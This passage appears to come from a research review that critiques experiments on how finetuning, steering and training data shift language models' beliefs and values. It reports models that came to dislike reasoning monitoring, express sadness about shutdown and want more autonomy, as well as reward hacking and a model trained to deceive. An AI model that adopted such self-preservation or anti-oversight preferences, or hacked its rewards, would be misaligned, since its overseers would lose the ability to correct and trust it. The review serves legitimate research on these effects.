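Chua and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on text containing claims of consciousness and examined their preferences. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises the results. The models disliked having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about shutdown, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. None of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks, and the effects were larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models.

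Because the text didn't state the preferences, the models can't have copied them from it. They may have reasoned that a conscious being has something to lose from shutdown, or they may equally have taken on the character of the conscious machine in fiction, which usually fears being switched off. The claim is about the model itself, so it is hard to tell whether the model believes it or is playing a role, as it was with "Claude always reward hacks".

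In one test, researchers would tell the model that engineers will restore it in an hour with its memory intact. Its sadness should then fade if it rests on a belief about loss, but would be more likely to persist if the model has borrowed a sad character. In another test, researchers would teach a model that some other company's system is conscious. If the model then objects to shutting that system down but doesn't mind its own shutdown, it has drawn a moral conclusion from a fact about another system.

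Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, removed the documents altogether. They took example answers that Chua and colleagues had released, some affirming consciousness and some denying it, and recorded three small models' activations on each. The consciousness vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

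v = (μ_affirm − μ_deny) / ‖μ_affirm − μ_deny‖.

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the activations made the models claim to be conscious. The researchers then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds.

| Rated subject | Original models | Steered models | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
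| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

The paper's title says that steering "restores human beliefs and values", but this table mostly shows the opposite. The original models already matched people closely on chatbots, technology and natural things, and steering moved them more than 4 points away. Only the rating for animals moved closer to people's.

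Almost everything also ends up rated near 7, so the steered models barely distinguish a chatbot from a person. A general push towards high ratings would produce the same result. The steady rating for humans is weak evidence against such a push because it started at 7. Kim and colleagues ran a placebo test that replaced mental attributes with physical ones such as durability, but it checked how safety training had changed the models' internal directions, not how steering changed their answers. Asking the steered models to rate durability would be more informative.

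The evidence on values comes from 95 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Kim and colleagues measured how much closer each model's spread of answers came to the human spread:

improvement = KL(human ‖ original) − KL(human ‖ steered),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average improvement was 0.83. Removing the direction that makes the models refuse harmful requests gave an improvement of 0.31. On whether there is life after death, scored from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), steering moved the answer from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61.

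These results fit the title better, but they have the same weakness. Steering made answers more positive across the survey, and such a shift brings a model closer to people wherever it started below them. The vector may also encode more than a claim about consciousness. One side of the contrast contains sentences like "As a language model, I am not sentient", so adding the vector could make a model speak less like an assistant and more like a person. It would then naturally answer questions about God and happiness as a person would.

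Steering is easy to switch off, but doing so doesn't answer the sixth question because it removes every effect of the vector at once, including any change of persona. Kim and colleagues say that future work has to test whether the claim of consciousness causes the other changes. Their experiment shows that one internal direction affects a wide range of survey answers, but it doesn't show that a belief connects them.

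Ishikawa and colleagues trained a preference for survival directly by rewarding five small models for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" as if they had feelings and wanted to continue existing. The resulting expressions of anxiety about ending are therefore not evidence about the effects of belief.

Their comparison is still worth using. The team trained two versions of each model from the same add-on weights with opposite rewards, and repeated every pair with five random seeds, for 50 runs in total. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the human-like version scored between 0.5 and 1.9 points lower than the other in all five models. The pairing makes general training damage an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether one version became less truthful or the other became more truthful. The benchmarks covered abilities, bias and truthfulness, so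 a study of belief change would also need value tests.

### True statements from partisan writers

Accurate training text can still carry a point of view. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that finetuning on defensible answers to economic questions shifted models' ideology in unrelated areas. Language models wrote the main datasets from the researchers' prompts, so the slant in the data could have come from the models that wrote it or from the prompts.

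To check whether the effect requires synthetic data, the team built two sets from material that think tanks had already published. The right-leaning set had 147 questions and answers from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute. The left-leaning set had 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. The team copied the answers word for word and used a model only to filter out 4 of the 263 candidates. GPT-4.1 models trained on these sets again produced some extreme outputs. The team rightly concludes only that the effect doesn't require synthetic data, and doesn't treat the result as a measure of how widely the ideology spreads.

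This addresses the question of who wrote the text unusually well, because hidden traits from a generator model are not needed to explain the result. But it replaces the generator with writers whose politics are well known, and a model can infer those politics from the facts they choose to explain. A model that has learned to answer like a Heritage Foundation author has reason to change its answers on unrelated social questions, even though learning how a corporate tax affects investment gives little reason to do so.

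The spread to unrelated areas is therefore evidence against the belief route here, although researchers who measured only economic opinions might have interpreted the same shift as a sensible response to new information. Rewriting each set's facts in the other side's voice would help separate the effect of the choice of facts from the effect of the voice.

### Falsehoods that the model wrote for itself

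Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, whose models became misaligned after training on harmless falsehoods, verify belief better than most. They started with 20 events and used a truth probe to select the 12 whose true outcome the untrained model clearly represented as true. Most of the others happened after the model's training data ended, so it had no belief to overturn. They also avoided hinting at either outcome in their questions. For Brexit, one question asked for an explainer on the 2016 referendum, and another asked for help planning a weekend in Paris from London.

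They also checked two cases for damage to the model's general abilities. General knowledge stayed within about a point of the original model's. Instruction-following was 5 to 8 points lower than in models trained on the true outcome, a gap too small to explain the misalignment but large enough to report.

The weak point is that the student model wrote its own training answers. For one set, its prompt told it to answer incorrectly and never admit it. Subliminal learning is most likely when the generator and the student share weights, so that set could have passed on a deceptive trait that no reader would find in the text. This might explain some of the extra misalignment, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute to the student's disbelief.

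One result counts against this explanation. The instruction to deceive was much the same for all 12 facts, yet misalignment rose steadily with how strongly the trained model still represented the truth, which a hidden trait of constant strength wouldn't cause. The trait could still be stronger when the generator contradicts something it strongly represents as true, so the best check would be to have a model from another family write the answers. The team's replications in two other models don't provide this check, because those models also trained on answers they had written themselves.

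Even with that doubt, readers should be suspicious of a value shift that follows training on a falsehood unless the paper shows that the model came to believe the falsehood.

### The compassion result, checked again

The checklist identifies a problem in the animal-welfare experiment that isn't visible from its headline figure of 77%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write the documents and to judge the answers. A judge may give higher scores to phrases and arguments that it tends to produce itself, and the documents taught the finetuned model to produce them. The models trained on questions and answers may have had less of that style to pick up. A judge from another model family could grade the saved answers again with little extra work.

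The gain extended to compassion for humans, which the documents never targeted, so the model is less likely to have learned only a narrow rule about animals. A general rise in concern for suffering could explain this, but a change in persona would explain it at least as well, since the documents' premise was that helpful assistants are naturally empathetic. The evaluation tested compassion, power-seeking and resistance to misuse, but not whether the model believed that premise. Brazilek and Tidmarsh checked whether leading questions caused the difference between the two methods, and the difference remained with neutral wording.

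Claims about durability also need careful reading. The paper claims in its list of contributions that the gains survive conventional finetuning, but reports in its abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 unrelated examples. A reader who saw only the list would expect a more durable effect. Both claims could be true if the model stayed more compassionate than it was originally but lost its lead over the question-and-answer models.

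Together, this result and the workshop paper's suggest, but don't show, that the assistant's role matters more than facts about animals. Documents about compassionate AI systems changed answers to moral questions, while documents about factory farming didn't change behaviour on downstream tasks. The tests differed too much to support a firmer conclusion. To find out whether the role matters more, one team would need to train the same model on both corpora.

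### When reinforcement learning comes after the documents

Some researchers train a model on documents and then reward it for a behaviour, which makes it harder to tell what caused its final values. In one experiment from *Shallow Beliefs*, the documents linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. The team measured how often four models gave consequentialist reasons on a set of ethical questions: the original, one trained on the documents, one rewarded for hacking, and one that had received both kinds of training.

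Training on the documents and then rewarding hacking made consequentialist reasons more common. The design is crossed, so a reader can compare the effect of the documents with and without the rewards. But the model learned to associate hacking with a style of moral thought. Rewarding hacking then brought out that style, much as the cheese conversations brought out affordability or patriotism. A model could do this by taking on the character of someone who hacks and thinks that way, without revising its values in light of a fact.

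Baines and colleagues show how much the later training matters. They compared models trained on documents about the trading charter with controls trained on unrelated text. After supervised training on cases where both policies agreed, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning, some quoted phrases that they could have seen only in the documents but still chose the cheapest crew.

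A small value shift after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the documents had little effect to begin with. Readers should look for a measurement taken after document finetuning but before reinforcement learning.

### The studies side by side

The table applies the six questions to the studies above and to three from earlier sections. "Unclear" means the main published claims are not enough to answer the question.

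| Study | Content of the training | Writer | Closest comparison | Belief check | Values tested where the claim is irrelevant | Belief withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | How Claude behaves and what its training rewards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Opposite claim | Indirect, from reasoning | Partly | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | What AI users want, with scenes of assistants at work | Gemma, for other model families | Other motives, mood, web text | Questions and truth probe | Yes, with a random device | Tried in a prompt, but the belief held |
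| Højmark and colleagues | What graders and other authorities prefer | Language model | Preferences reversed | Questions and reasoning | No | No, only reversed between copies |
| *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* | Farming, gig work and overdiagnosis | Language model | Political conversations | Unclear | Yes, loosely related questions | Unclear |
| Kim and colleagues | None, only steering | Example answers from another team | Removal of the refusal direction | Self-report | Yes, broad survey | Only by ending all steering |
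| Ishikawa and colleagues | Rewards for expressing feelings and a wish to survive | The model, which also graded itself | Opposite reward | None | No, mainly abilities | No |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | Economic questions and answers | Language models, then think tanks | Opposite politics | Unclear | Yes, unrelated areas | Unclear |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | False outcomes of real events | The model in training | True outcomes | Truth probe | Yes, unrelated questions | No |
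| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Helpful AI systems develop empathy | Gemini, which also graded the answers | Questions and answers | None | Partly, compassion for humans | No |

The most common gap is in the last column, where no study has a clear yes. Kumar and colleagues came closest, but their models kept believing the claim, so the test couldn't show what would happen to the models' values without the belief. One likely reason is that teams who implant beliefs usually count persistence as success and have little reason to undo their own work. A team that already has a trained model with a value shift could run the missing experiment with little more than a correction corpus and a control model.
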